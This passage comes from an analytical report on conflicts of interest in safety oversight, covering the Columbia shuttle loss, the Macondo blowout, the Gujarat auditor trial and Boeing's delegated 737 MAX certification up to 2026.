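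Some senior managers told the board that there had been no undue pressure, but workers disagreed, and the board believed the workers. The link between the date and the foam decision is less certain. NASA had accepted foam damage for two decades before anybody chose the date, so the schedule can't be why managers thought foam was harmless, though it may be why they broke with their own practice in October 2002. Declaring a formal anomaly could have delayed the next flight, which had to bring home a station crew before it passed a 180-day limit in orbit, and any delay would also have pushed back Node 2. The board found only that the date "may have begun to influence" managers' decisions.

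### Three requests for pictures

Columbia launched on 16 January 2003 on a science mission that did not involve the station. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of bipod foam hit its left wing at roughly 500 miles an hour. Film analysts saw the strike the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the point of impact. The analysts asked Wayne Hale, a Shuttle manager at Kennedy, to get pictures of the wing in orbit, which the military could take.

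Boeing engineers spent the weekend estimating the damage with Crater, a formula for how deeply debris penetrates a tile. Earlier tests had validated the formula for pieces of up to three cubic inches, but this piece was about 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times as large. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The engineers discounted the result because the formula had overestimated damage in the tests with small pieces and did not account for the tile's denser bottom layer.

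The team had only a similar formula, based on tests with ice, for the panels on the wing's leading edge. It predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees, and in one of the team's scenarios the foam struck a panel at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the team judged that the panel would survive. Some members were uncomfortable with this judgment, and the whole team wanted pictures to reduce the uncertainty. The foam had broken a panel, and hot gas later entered the wing through the hole.

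On 21 January the team asked Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead it, to request the pictures. He wrote to his engineering managers, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" A manager at United Space Alliance had made a similar inquiry for his own engineers. Hale and another Shuttle official contacted the Defense Department, which began to prepare.

Linda Ham chaired the team of managers in charge of the flight. When she learned of these contacts on 22 January, she asked several colleagues whether anybody had a "requirement" for pictures, and they said no. She did not ask the engineers studying the damage. NASA withdrew its request within 90 minutes of making it.

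According to notes obtained by the board, Ham explained that nothing could be done about any damage. She was also concerned that turning the Shuttle for the pictures would interrupt its experiments. But nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good the pictures could be. The board later described a difficult rescue or repair that might have brought the crew home, but nobody at NASA could attempt it without knowing about the hole.

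The burden of proof had fallen on the people who were worried, as it had the night before Challenger's launch. Managers would not ask for pictures until Rocha's team showed that the damage was dangerous, which the team could not do without pictures. On 21 January Ham told Dittemore by email that the official argument from October for flying with foam losses "was lousy then and still is". Both had attended the October review without challenging the argument. Ham was now mainly concerned about the next mission, which she was helping to prepare and which needed a better argument before it could launch.

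### Who paid the safety staff

NASA's safety officials could have intervened on 22 January. Mike Card, a safety manager at headquarters, called a Shuttle safety official at Johnson Space Center about getting pictures. The official replied that he had been told the strike was "in-family", NASA's term for a problem within its past experience. Card also called O'Connor, who left the decision to the Shuttle's managers. O'Connor's office advised on safety across NASA but did not control it. Timidity is unlikely to explain his choice, since he had once given up his job over a safety dispute.

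The Rogers Commission had recommended an office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA created the office in 1986 without giving it that authority. Each spaceflight centre kept its own safety staff, funded mostly by the activities they were supposed to oversee. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, as GAO was then called, concluded that NASA "did not have an independent and effective safety organization" and proposed central funding. NASA had still not adopted the proposal when Columbia was lost.

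In 2002, a task force supported by the RAND Corporation suggested that a launch should require three "keys", held by NASA, the contractor and an independent safety body. The board did not think this a perfect solution, but it agreed that an independent body should have the power to halt launch preparations and to intervene after launch if something went wrong. The strike on Columbia happened after launch, so responding to it would have required the second power.

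### What the board asked for

The House Committee on Science's *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003), the record of a hearing held nine days after the board reported, reproduces the board's summary of its remedy, an independent technical authority with complete control over specifications, requirements and any waivers to them. Under the full recommendation, headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, so Dittemore's panel could not have downgraded the October foam loss on its own.

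The board told NASA to give the headquarters safety office its own budget and direct line authority over the Shuttle's safety staff, who would then take their orders from that office. It also told NASA to match the flight schedule to its resources and to check regularly that any risk taken to meet a deadline was "recognized, understood, and acceptable".

The first two measures resembled the Navy's SUBSAFE arrangement, and NASA could carry them out on its own. It had less control over the schedule, because the White House had set the test that made Node 2 so important. Independence was not enough on its own either, since the misleading 99% estimate came from the headquarters safety office, which was already outside the Shuttle programme. An authority that can refuse waivers also needs enough engineers to judge the arguments for them.

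In September 2003, Sherwood Boehlert, who chaired the House Committee on Science, was already worried that NASA was hurrying to meet unrealistic launch dates and that the safety changes it was advertising did not appear to address the problems the board had identified.

### What NASA built

One of those early changes was the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which NASA announced in the summer of 2003, shortly before the board reported. The centre is based at Langley Research Center in Virginia and brings together specialists from across NASA and outside it to run their own tests and analyses of difficult problems. It is funded centrally, and engineers worried about a programme can approach it directly. Such a centre could have given Rocha's team better tools than Crater and a more senior ally when they asked for pictures. It supplied the expertise the board wanted, but it advises programmes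 and does not control their requirements, so it lacked the authority the board also wanted.

NASA's first technical authority came closer to the board's design. It made the agency's chief engineer responsible for technical requirements, and he issued warrants to individual senior engineers. Each warrant holder decided on requirements and waivers for one system or one field of engineering, outside the programme's chain of command. Each waiver was therefore the responsibility of a named expert who was not accountable for the launch date. The weakness was that a few warrant holders depended on the centres' engineering departments for most of their information and analysis.

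Michael Griffin, who succeeded O'Keefe in 2005, replaced the system in 2006. NASA thought that the warrant holders were too separate from the departments that employed most of its experts, and that a second set of technical leaders blurred responsibility. Under the new structure, technical authority ran from the head of NASA through the chief engineer and the directors of the centres to the lead engineer on each programme. The safety staff had a parallel line of authority. If a programme manager and a technical authority disagree, either can take the dispute to the next level up, and the head of NASA decides if nobody below can settle it. NASA still used this structure when it assessed Boeing's Starliner capsule.

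The 2006 design gave the authority more expertise but took away some of its independence. The board had wanted an authority with no connection to cost or schedule. A centre director does not manage the programme's budget, but much of the centre's work may depend on that programme. The final decision also belongs to NASA's administrator, who answers to the White House for both cost and schedule. In 2002 the administrator, O'Keefe, was receiving monthly briefings on the days left before Node 2.

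Griffin faced such a decision in June 2006, at the readiness review for the second Shuttle flight after Columbia. On the first, in July 2005, the external tank had again shed a large piece of foam. O'Connor and the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, recommended against launching until engineers had redesigned another area of foam on the tank. Griffin overruled them. He argued that foam damage would put the vehicle at risk but not the crew, who could shelter on the Space Station until a rescue. The Shuttle launched on 4 July and returned safely.

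This was a great improvement on Challenger, where the objections never reached the top of the Shuttle programme. Two senior officials who did not manage launches had put their objections on record, and the head of the agency had to answer them. But they could not stop the launch, and the safe return does not show that Griffin was right. The Shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without a loss before it retired in 2011, but this is weak evidence that the new oversight worked. At the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of such a run was already about 67%, and NASA had also removed the foam ramp that destroyed Columbia and begun inspecting the heat shield in orbit.

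## The Macondo blowout and who pays the inspector, 2010 to 2013

NASA and the Navy mostly check programmes they run themselves, whereas in offshore oil drilling a government agency polices private companies. On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. The explosion and fire killed 11 people and destroyed the rig, and the well released more than four million barrels of oil, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama set up to find the causes.

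BP designed the well and made most of the important decisions. Transocean owned the rig, which BP leased for about $533,000 a day, and Halliburton supplied the cement. The crew had finished drilling and was preparing to close the well and leave. Until then, the weight of the drilling mud had held back the oil and gas. The crew was about to replace much of the mud with lighter seawater, and the cement at the bottom of the well would then have to hold back the oil and gas.

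### The decisions that saved rig time

The cement did not seal the well. The Commission's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), by a team under the lawyer Fred Bartlit, could not establish exactly why. The team listed nine decisions that had increased the risk although a safer course was available. Seven of them saved time:

| What the companies did | Who decided |
|---|---|
| Did not wait for more centralisers, which hold the steel pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement flows evenly around it | BP, onshore |
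| Pumped the cement without waiting for the results of a stability test or redesigning the mixture | Halliburton and perhaps BP, onshore |
| Did not run a cement evaluation log, a survey of the cement with an instrument lowered into the well | BP, onshore |
| Used leftover chemicals to separate the mud from the seawater, which avoided the need to dispose of them | BP, onshore |
| Installed no extra barrier before removing the mud | BP, onshore |
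| Did not investigate strange pressure readings further | BP and perhaps Transocean, on the rig |
| Did other jobs while replacing the mud, which made a leak harder to notice | Transocean and perhaps BP, on the rig |

BP's engineers skipped the log because they judged the cement mainly by whether fluid had escaped into the surrounding rock during pumping. They saw no loss and sent the survey crew home, but the absence of loss was weak evidence that the cement had sealed the well.

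BP's January plan called for at least 11 centralisers, but its engineers ordered late and had only six of the design they wanted. When Halliburton's computer model predicted gaps in the cement, BP flew 15 more to the rig. John Guide, who led the well team from Houston, decided not to use them. He thought they might catch on the way down, and complained that "it will take ten hrs to install them". Ten hours at the rig's daily rate cost about $222,000, little compared with the $142 million BP had already spent on the well. Bartlit's team could not tell whether using only six had contributed to the blowout.

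The investigators suggested that BP may have thought the log was unnecessary because a pressure test was coming, and that an extra plug was inefficient because there was already cement below. Either argument might be reasonable by itself, but a team that drops each safeguard because it trusts another can end up relying on only one, in this case the pressure test.

BP required specialists from outside the project to review the well's design and risks before drilling started. Almost all the decisions that may have contributed to the blowout came after that review, and no similar review took place during drilling. BP's formal process for approving changes covered departures from the original well plan but not the procedures for closing the well, which the team revised repeatedly in the last nine days.

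### How the crew misread the pressure test

The negative pressure test was supposed to show whether the well would stay sealed without the heavy mud. The crew replaced some of the mud with seawater, closed a rubber seal around the drill pipe and opened a valve at the top to let the pressure fall to zero. They would then close the valve and watch the gauge. The pressure stays at zero if the well is sealed and rises if oil or gas is leaking in.

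The pressure rose after each of three attempts to release it, to 1,262 pounds per square inch, then 773, then 1,400. The last figure was about what experts would have expected if there had been no cement in the well.

According to the BP staff present, Jason Anderson, a Transocean supervisor, attributed the reading to a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud above the rubber seal pressed down on it and raised the pressure below. Every industry expert Bartlit's team consulted said no such effect exists. Even if it did, releasing the pressure would have removed the effect. Anderson died in the explosion and Transocean disputes this account, so the details of the conversation are uncertain.

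BP's two senior men on the rig, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, then had the crew repeat the test on the kill line, a separate pipe to the same part of the well. Bartlit's team compared the two pipes to straws in one glass, which should show the same pressure. The kill line stayed at zero for 30 minutes while the drill pipe still read 1,400 psi. The group accepted the zero and declared the test a success. Perkin-Elmer's staff had done much the same with Hubble's mirror, trusting the instrument that supported their view and explaining away the others.

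One of the earlier shortcuts, using leftover chemicals as the separating fluid, may have caused the false zero. The chemicals were thick fluids designed to plug cracks in rock, and BP had pumped in 454 barrels of them, more than twice the usual amount of separating fluid. Some leaked below the seal and may have blocked the kill line. The crew knew about the leak and could have flushed the fluid out and started again, but that would have taken time.

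Neither company had a standard procedure for the test or trained its staff to interpret the results. Nobody on the rig had calculated what the gauges should show, and there is no sign that anybody asked BP's engineers in Houston for help. About an hour after the test, Vidrine told one of them by phone that there had been a problem but the crew had resolved it. The engineer had the rig's data on his screen. The crew went on replacing mud with seawater, and the well blew out within about two hours.

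### Whether BP traded safety for money

The well was at least 38 days late and nearly 50% over its original budget of $96 million. BP compared the time for every task with the fastest on record, and bonuses depended partly on drilling speed. Its risk register for the well covered time and cost but not safety. Staff evaluations put safety first, but they measured it by injuries and safety meetings, which are much easier to measure than a rising chance of a blowout. This is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described, and it arose both between speed and safety and, within safety, between preventing injuries and preventing blowouts.

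At a public hearing in November 2010, Bartlit said that his team had found no one who had consciously chosen money over safety. Nearly all the witnesses denied that cost or delay had put them under extra pressure. In its early findings, the Commission said the risky decisions had saved the companies "significant time (and money)", according to ABC13's *Commission releases key findings of BP oil spill investigation*. In his final report, Bartlit called it a reasonable inference that the overruns had affected decisions, "conscious or unconscious". In 2014 a federal judge in New Orleans found that BP had consciously disregarded known risks.

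The list of time-saving decisions is weak evidence of motive. The investigators chose decisions that had raised the risk and left out those where BP had spent time to lower it. On a rig that costs more than $22,000 an hour, most omissions save money, whatever the reason for them. For example, BP used little cement and pumped it slowly because it feared that more pressure would fracture the rock. That fear was justified, but the engineers focused so completely on it that they never assessed how their precautions together would affect the cement.

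### The agency that collected the oil revenue

The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, enforced safety on offshore rigs and was supposed to do so independently, but it also collected the government's income from offshore oil. The Commission found that this gave it a financial incentive to promote drilling. Strict enforcement could delay the income by which others would judge the agency.

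The agency also lacked people who could challenge an oil company. One engineer in its New Orleans office reviewed several hundred drilling permits a year. On 16 April BP asked to set a cement plug 3,000 feet below the seabed, although the rules allowed no more than 1,000. BP explained why in 40 words, and the agency agreed in less than 90 minutes. The official who approved the request told Bartlit's team that he had no expertise in the equipment BP had cited as its reason. Other officials had noticed risks in the well's design but did not suggest changes, and one explained that he might be held responsible if his advice caused trouble.

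The rules also did not require a negative pressure test, although industry experts agreed that one was crucial for a well like Macondo. BP had told the agency it would do the test, but the agency had no standard for judging the result.

The agency's lack of expertise and the missing rules are much better documented than any link between its interest in revenue and a particular approval at Macondo. Separating revenue collection from safety oversight would remove a bad incentive, but it would not by itself give the agency engineers able to question a cement design. Bartlit's team doubted that more inspectors on the rig would have prevented the blowout. As at Hubble, inspectors would have needed the expertise to interpret the test and the power to stop work.

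The Interior Department renamed the agency in June 2010 and moved revenue collection to a separate office that October. A year later, it divided the rest between a bureau that leases the seabed and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement. The safety bureau's first director was Bromwich, whose testimony to Congress on the disaster is titled *Gulf Coast Oil Spill Investigation Report* (2011).

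New rules required operators to run negative pressure tests and to file the procedure and pass criteria in advance. Operators also had to adopt a safety and environmental management system, a written programme for identifying hazards and controlling changes and contractors' work. They had to have it audited regularly, at first with the option of using their own staff. A 2013 revision required an accredited outside firm to lead the audit, but the operator still chose and paid the firm.

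In 2016 the department planned to approve the firms that certify blowout preventers, the valves meant to shut a well in an emergency. It abandoned that plan in 2019 and let operators use other independent certifiers. In 2023 it tightened some of the equipment rules again.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

An inspector who depends on the inspected company for the next contract has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody offers a bribe. Financial auditors and credit rating agencies work under the same arrangement, and the funding of AI evaluators raises a similar question. The strongest experimental evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year trial with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

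Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor, who visited three times a year and sent pollution readings to the regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications and fresh certification every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. An auditor who did all the work for the average fee would have lost about 16,000 rupees, so many evidently didn't do all of it.

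The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, they made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- They sent staff from independent engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to the repeat checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

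Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the repeat checks found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with only 19% of the repeat readings.

The four changes together cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new system, which no longer chose and paid their auditors. Better auditors joining the new system therefore cannot explain the whole improvement.

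Plants under the new system also polluted less, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations below the comparison group's about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction came from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the reduction in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the average difference, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

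The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. At plants whose wastewater received no further treatment, one common measure of pollution averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30, so a plant could cut its pollution a great deal and still exceed the limit. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders, which probably explains why those plants reduced their pollution most. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. Honest reports might have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had never used them.

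### What another inspector could copy

The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together and had too few plants to test each one. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that the pay had a separate effect, but the researchers had not randomised when it started. They argued that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat checks, a plant could still bribe an assigned auditor, and if plants kept choosing their auditors, lenient auditors would still win business. A regulator that copied only the central payment might not get the same result.

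The trial also had the advantage that two people could measure emissions in the same way. Repeat visits to plants under the new system usually came within a couple of weeks of the audit and used the same method at the same place. Emissions vary from day to day, but if an auditor's readings are consistently lower over many visits, the auditor is understating them. The researchers could therefore pay auditors for accuracy without relying on anybody's opinion.

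A reviewer's opinion on whether a new design is safe enough is harder to check directly. Honest experts may disagree, and a system that works for years may still have been a bad risk. Paying reviewers to agree with a second expert could teach them to predict that expert's answer instead of thinking for themselves. A central body could still assign and pay reviewers, but random assignment needs a pool of qualified people without close ties to the company, and there may be very few for a new technology.

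Macondo required both kinds of check. Deciding whether the cement plan was acceptable, given all its risks, took judgement, and good engineers might have disagreed. But anyone in Houston who was trained in the test could have checked the 1,400 psi reading on the drill pipe.

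## Boeing: checks delegated to the manufacturer, 2005 to 2026

The polluting plants in Gujarat had to hire outside auditors, but in American aviation many of the people who decide whether a new airliner meets the safety rules work for the company that built it. Boeing employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX, the latest version of an airliner from the 1960s. Two MAXs crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. On both flights, a faulty sensor led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left that software out of the pilots' manual.

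### How delegation works

American airlines cannot fly a new aircraft model until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds that the design complies with safety regulations. The manufacturer proposes how it will show compliance with each rule, and the FAA decides which findings to make itself. For the rest, an employee of the manufacturer examines the test results and calculations and signs a finding on the FAA's behalf if they show compliance. Other employees inspect each finished aircraft and issue its airworthiness certificate, which is the last step of production.

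Manufacturers have for decades employed engineers who carry out checks on the FAA's behalf, but the FAA used to appoint each engineer individually. In 2005 it introduced Organization Designation Authorization, which lets an authorised company run its own certification unit and choose the unit's members. Boeing received this authority in 2009. The members of its unit have to represent the FAA, while Boeing pays their salaries and decides their promotions. This arrangement is close to what the IEEE standard calls internal verification, in which each kind of independence is only conditional.

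The case for delegation rests on expertise and the volume of work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, wrote in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that delegation is common around the world because it gives regulators access to experts they could not otherwise draw on. In March 2019 Dan Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told the Senate that taking all the work back would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

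That estimate covers a lot of routine work. The FAA is roughly meant to keep the findings where a mistake might kill people and delegate the rest. To choose well, it must know which parts of a design are dangerous, and it depends largely on the manufacturer for that information. The international reviewers thought that delegating a high share of findings was not unsafe in itself if the FAA stayed closely involved. They concluded that the office overseeing Boeing may have had too few specialists for the MAX, and that some of its engineers had little experience with key technical aspects of the aircraft.

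### The aim of avoiding simulator training

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without flight simulator training, which costs airlines money and takes pilots off the schedule. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by its Democratic staff, Boeing's chief project engineer called avoiding this training a design objective. In December 2011, Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing $200 million to nearly $400 million on Southwest's aircraft alone.

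The goal affected the design as well as the sales contract. In 2013 an engineer proposed a computed airspeed display that pilots could compare with the measured speed, as on the larger Boeing 787. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training.

The MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system because, according to the minutes, presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A delegated employee, who was supposed to represent the FAA,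 agreed to the plan.

The description mattered because the FAA had first certified the 737 in 1967, and a company that modifies an approved design has to show compliance again only for the parts it changes and the areas those changes affect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this procedure, but that the procedure did not adequately address how all the changes worked together or how pilots would cope with them. Bloomfield and Rushby fairly point out that the MAX met requirements that did not cover the hazard, but this gap existed partly because Boeing had a financial reason to make MCAS sound familiar.

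A simulator test in November 2012 should also have made Boeing reconsider. One of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he judged the result catastrophic. The FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four employees with delegated FAA authority knew of it. The House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. Boeing replied that it had no obligation to share those documents.

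### How MCAS outgrew its safety assessment

Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely make. Flight tests then showed that the MAX also behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at low speed too. A single activation could now move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original limit of 0.6.

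The change made the assumption about reaction times much more important. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move it about 1.1 degrees if the pilot took four seconds to respond, and could move it the full 2.5 degrees if the pilot took ten. The original version would have reached its limit in just over two seconds, so a slow response would have made much less difference.

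Hours after the managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. The House committee could not establish whether anybody had coordinated the two decisions. Its investigators and the international reviewers found that knowledge of the final system was scattered:

| Who | What they missed |
|---|---|
| Boeing's safety analysts | Did not re-evaluate MCAS or analyse its possible failures after the redesign |
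| Boeing's chief project engineer | Approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor, could activate repeatedly, or had produced the ten-second test result |
| FAA officials who approved the change to the manual | Did not know of the redesign until after the first crash |
| The FAA board that decided on pilot training | Was not fully aware of MCAS and could not judge what training pilots needed |
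| The FAA's technical staff | Received information about MCAS in fragments, through separate groups |

The chief project engineer, Michael Teal, said he had relied on the advice of the programme's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him. In a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training board about MCAS. Prosecutors charged one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, with fraud, but a jury acquitted him in 2022.

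The arithmetic in the safety assessment was also doubtful. Boeing rated the relevant MCAS failure as "hazardous", and the rules allow such a failure only if its probability is at most one in ten million. To meet that limit, the assessment multiplied the chance of a system failure by one in a thousand, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in a less usual part of its flight range. A failure with a probability of one in ten thousand could therefore pass. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the FAA had published the one-in-a-thousand figure to help choose flight tests. The reduction also made little sense for a faulty sensor, which could set off MCAS in an ordinary climb, as it did before both crashes.

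Several people at Boeing had noticed the danger. In December 2015 a delegated employee asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS. After a test flight in June 2016, a delegated employee raised concerns about false sensor readings and about the way MCAS worked against the pilot. Colleagues, especially test pilots, dismissed these concerns, which never reached the FAA.

At Hubble, the quality staff had no access to the decisive tests and could not have interpreted them. Boeing's delegated employees had both the access and the expertise, but they settled their doubts with colleagues instead of taking them to the FAA. The international reviewers believed that if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a formal analysis of this new use of the stabiliser. The reviewers thought this analysis would probably have shown that MCAS could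 overpower the pilots' main means of raising the nose.

Delegated employees also knew about a faulty alert. The MAX had two sensors that could trigger MCAS, and the alert was supposed to warn pilots when the sensors' readings disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing learned that the alert did not work on most of the fleet. A delegated employee agreed to let Boeing postpone the repair until 2020, and Boeing did not tell its customers until after the first crash. By then it had delivered about 200 MAXs with the faulty alert. The FAA did not consider the alert essential to safety, but Boeing had included it in the approved design, which each aircraft was supposed to match.

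### Pressure on the checkers

The MAX programme kept a countdown clock in its conference room, much as NASA had sent its managers a countdown to Node 2. The programme's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, called the clock an "excitement generator" but acknowledged that it also reminded staff of the schedule. In 2012 Boeing saved money by cutting 2,000 hours from repeat tests of the aircraft's electronics. That cut came nearly four years before the redesign, so it is weak evidence of why nobody analysed the final version of MCAS. The minutes of June 2013 are much better evidence of motive, because the people at the meeting wrote down what they were trying to avoid.

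In 2016, at the height of certification, Boeing surveyed its delegated employees. Of those who replied, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House committee obtained the results from a whistleblower. The true share who felt pressure could be lower if those people were more inclined to reply, or higher if they were too frightened to. Employees who felt pressure also did not necessarily give in to it. The FAA (2020) proposed $1.25 million in penalties against Boeing over pressure and improper reporting lines at its South Carolina plant, which builds the 787. It found that the delegated employees there had still done their duty before issuing certificates.

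FAA employees can face pressure too. The House committee found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing. In a draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff in 2020, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry, and 49% did not believe it would deal with safety concerns. Moving every finding from Boeing to the FAA would have removed the conflict of interest over salaries, but the FAA's engineers would still have needed managers who supported them.

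### What Congress changed in 2020

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but tried to make the employees who do the delegated checks more independent. The FAA must now approve each new member of a company's certification unit, as it did before 2005, and assign its own staff to advise the unit's members. Members may speak to the FAA directly, and the law forbids company managers to interfere with their work.

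Other provisions addressed how MCAS had escaped review. Manufacturers must give the FAA safety-critical information, including how a system works and how it might fail if it can operate important controls without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates a finding on a critical design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond. If these rules had applied in 2016, Boeing could not lawfully have kept the full details of MCAS from the FAA, and it would have been very hard to leave the ten-second test out of the discussion.

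After the two crashes, Congress also barred the FAA from certifying any airliner after December 2022 that lacked a modern alerting system, which helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first. The 737 was the only Boeing airliner without one, because the FAA had accepted Boeing's argument that installing it on the MAX would be impractical and expensive. Boeing had not finished two further versions of the MAX by the deadline, and Congress exempted them that month on condition that Boeing make two other safety improvements to the fleet. Congress had made an exception the first time the rule could have delayed deliveries. The substitutes may still have been sensible, since pilots often fly several versions of the 737 and benefit from similar cockpits.

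The law also required a panel of outside experts to examine Boeing's safety culture and its certification unit. The panel reported in February 2024 that a reorganisation had given managers fewer opportunities to interfere with delegated employees or retaliate against them. It found that retaliation was still possible, particularly in pay and the order of layoffs in a downturn. This is harder to prevent by law than open threats, because an engineer who gets a poor raise will have trouble proving the reason for it.

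### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at nearly 15,000 feet. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening that some airlines use for an emergency exit. Nobody was sitting beside it. A few people had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely. The aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have held the plug in place.

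Workers had removed the plug so that a supplier's staff could repair damaged rivets nearby. Boeing's procedure required workers to record the removal of such a part, but nobody did. The record would have prompted an inspection after the plug was reinstalled. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, concluded in 2025 that Boeing had not given its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight to follow the procedure consistently. It also criticised the FAA because its inspections had not made Boeing correct a repeated problem with these records.

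The Navy's submarine programme depends on a similar rule, but neither Boeing nor the FAA made sure that Boeing's workers followed theirs. An inspector who looks only for unfinished paperwork will miss work for which no one started any.

Delegated employees with more independence from Boeing would probably not have caught this fault at the end of the line. In 2019 the FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX, so FAA inspectors were responsible for the Alaska aircraft's certificate. By the time they saw the finished cabin, interior panels covered the plug. The accident therefore supports watching the work while the bolts are still visible, but it is weak evidence against delegating the final certificate. It also shows that the 2020 reform was narrow, because most of its provisions on delegation concerned the approval of new designs.

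The FAA's strongest response was to limit production to 38 MAXs a month, a cap that Aviación al Día (2025) linked to the accident. A production limit makes poor quality cost the company money, which managers notice, and gives them less reason to hurry because they cannot earn more by doing so.

### The 2025 penalty and the return of Boeing's powers

In September 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3,139,319 against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It had found hundreds of breaches of quality rules at Boeing's factory near Seattle and at Spirit AeroSystems, the supplier that built the MAX's fuselages. Boeing had also sought airworthiness certificates for two aircraft that were not fit to fly.

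One charge concerned the kind of pressure on delegated employees that Congress had tried to stop. A delegated employee had determined that a MAX did not meet the applicable standards, and another Boeing employee pressed them to approve it anyway so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The FAA did not announce whether the delegated employee gave in. Boeing said it was reviewing the penalty and pointed to the safety and quality plan it had adopted under FAA supervision in 2024 (Michigan Public, 2025).

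The ban on interference did not prevent it, although the FAA detected and punished this instance. The FAA used its maximum legal authority, but the fine was only about what Boeing would have owed Southwest on three aircraft if the FAA had required simulator training. A manager who weighs such a fine against a late delivery has little reason to change. The production cap was a far more expensive penalty.

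Two weeks later the FAA (2025) announced that Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates for some MAXs and 787s. Boeing had lost this power for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. From 29 September, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternating weeks. The FAA had already renewed Boeing's wider authority for three years that spring.

After eight months, the FAA (2026) found that production quality was comparable whether the FAA or Boeing had issued the certificates. On 20 July 2026 it returned the job to Boeing for all MAXs and 787s. Alternating weeks gave the FAA a better comparison than most regulators have, because both sides examined aircraft from the same factories over the same months. But Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing the results and that their powers depended on them, so they had a strong reason to be careful. The comparison was also better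 at detecting common faults than rare ones. If one aircraft in 200 had a dangerous fault on average, there would be about a 37% chance that none of the next 200 had it.

The FAA mainly argued that its inspectors could now spend more time on earlier stages of production. After the missing bolts, this is a sensible use of limited staff. Its effect on safety depends on whether the inspectors actually move to the factory floor and the agency resists later cuts to their number. The arrangement also gives delegated employees back a decision that can directly delay deliveries, less than three years after the pressure incident for which the FAA fined Boeing.

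### Starliner and the test that would have taken 25 hours

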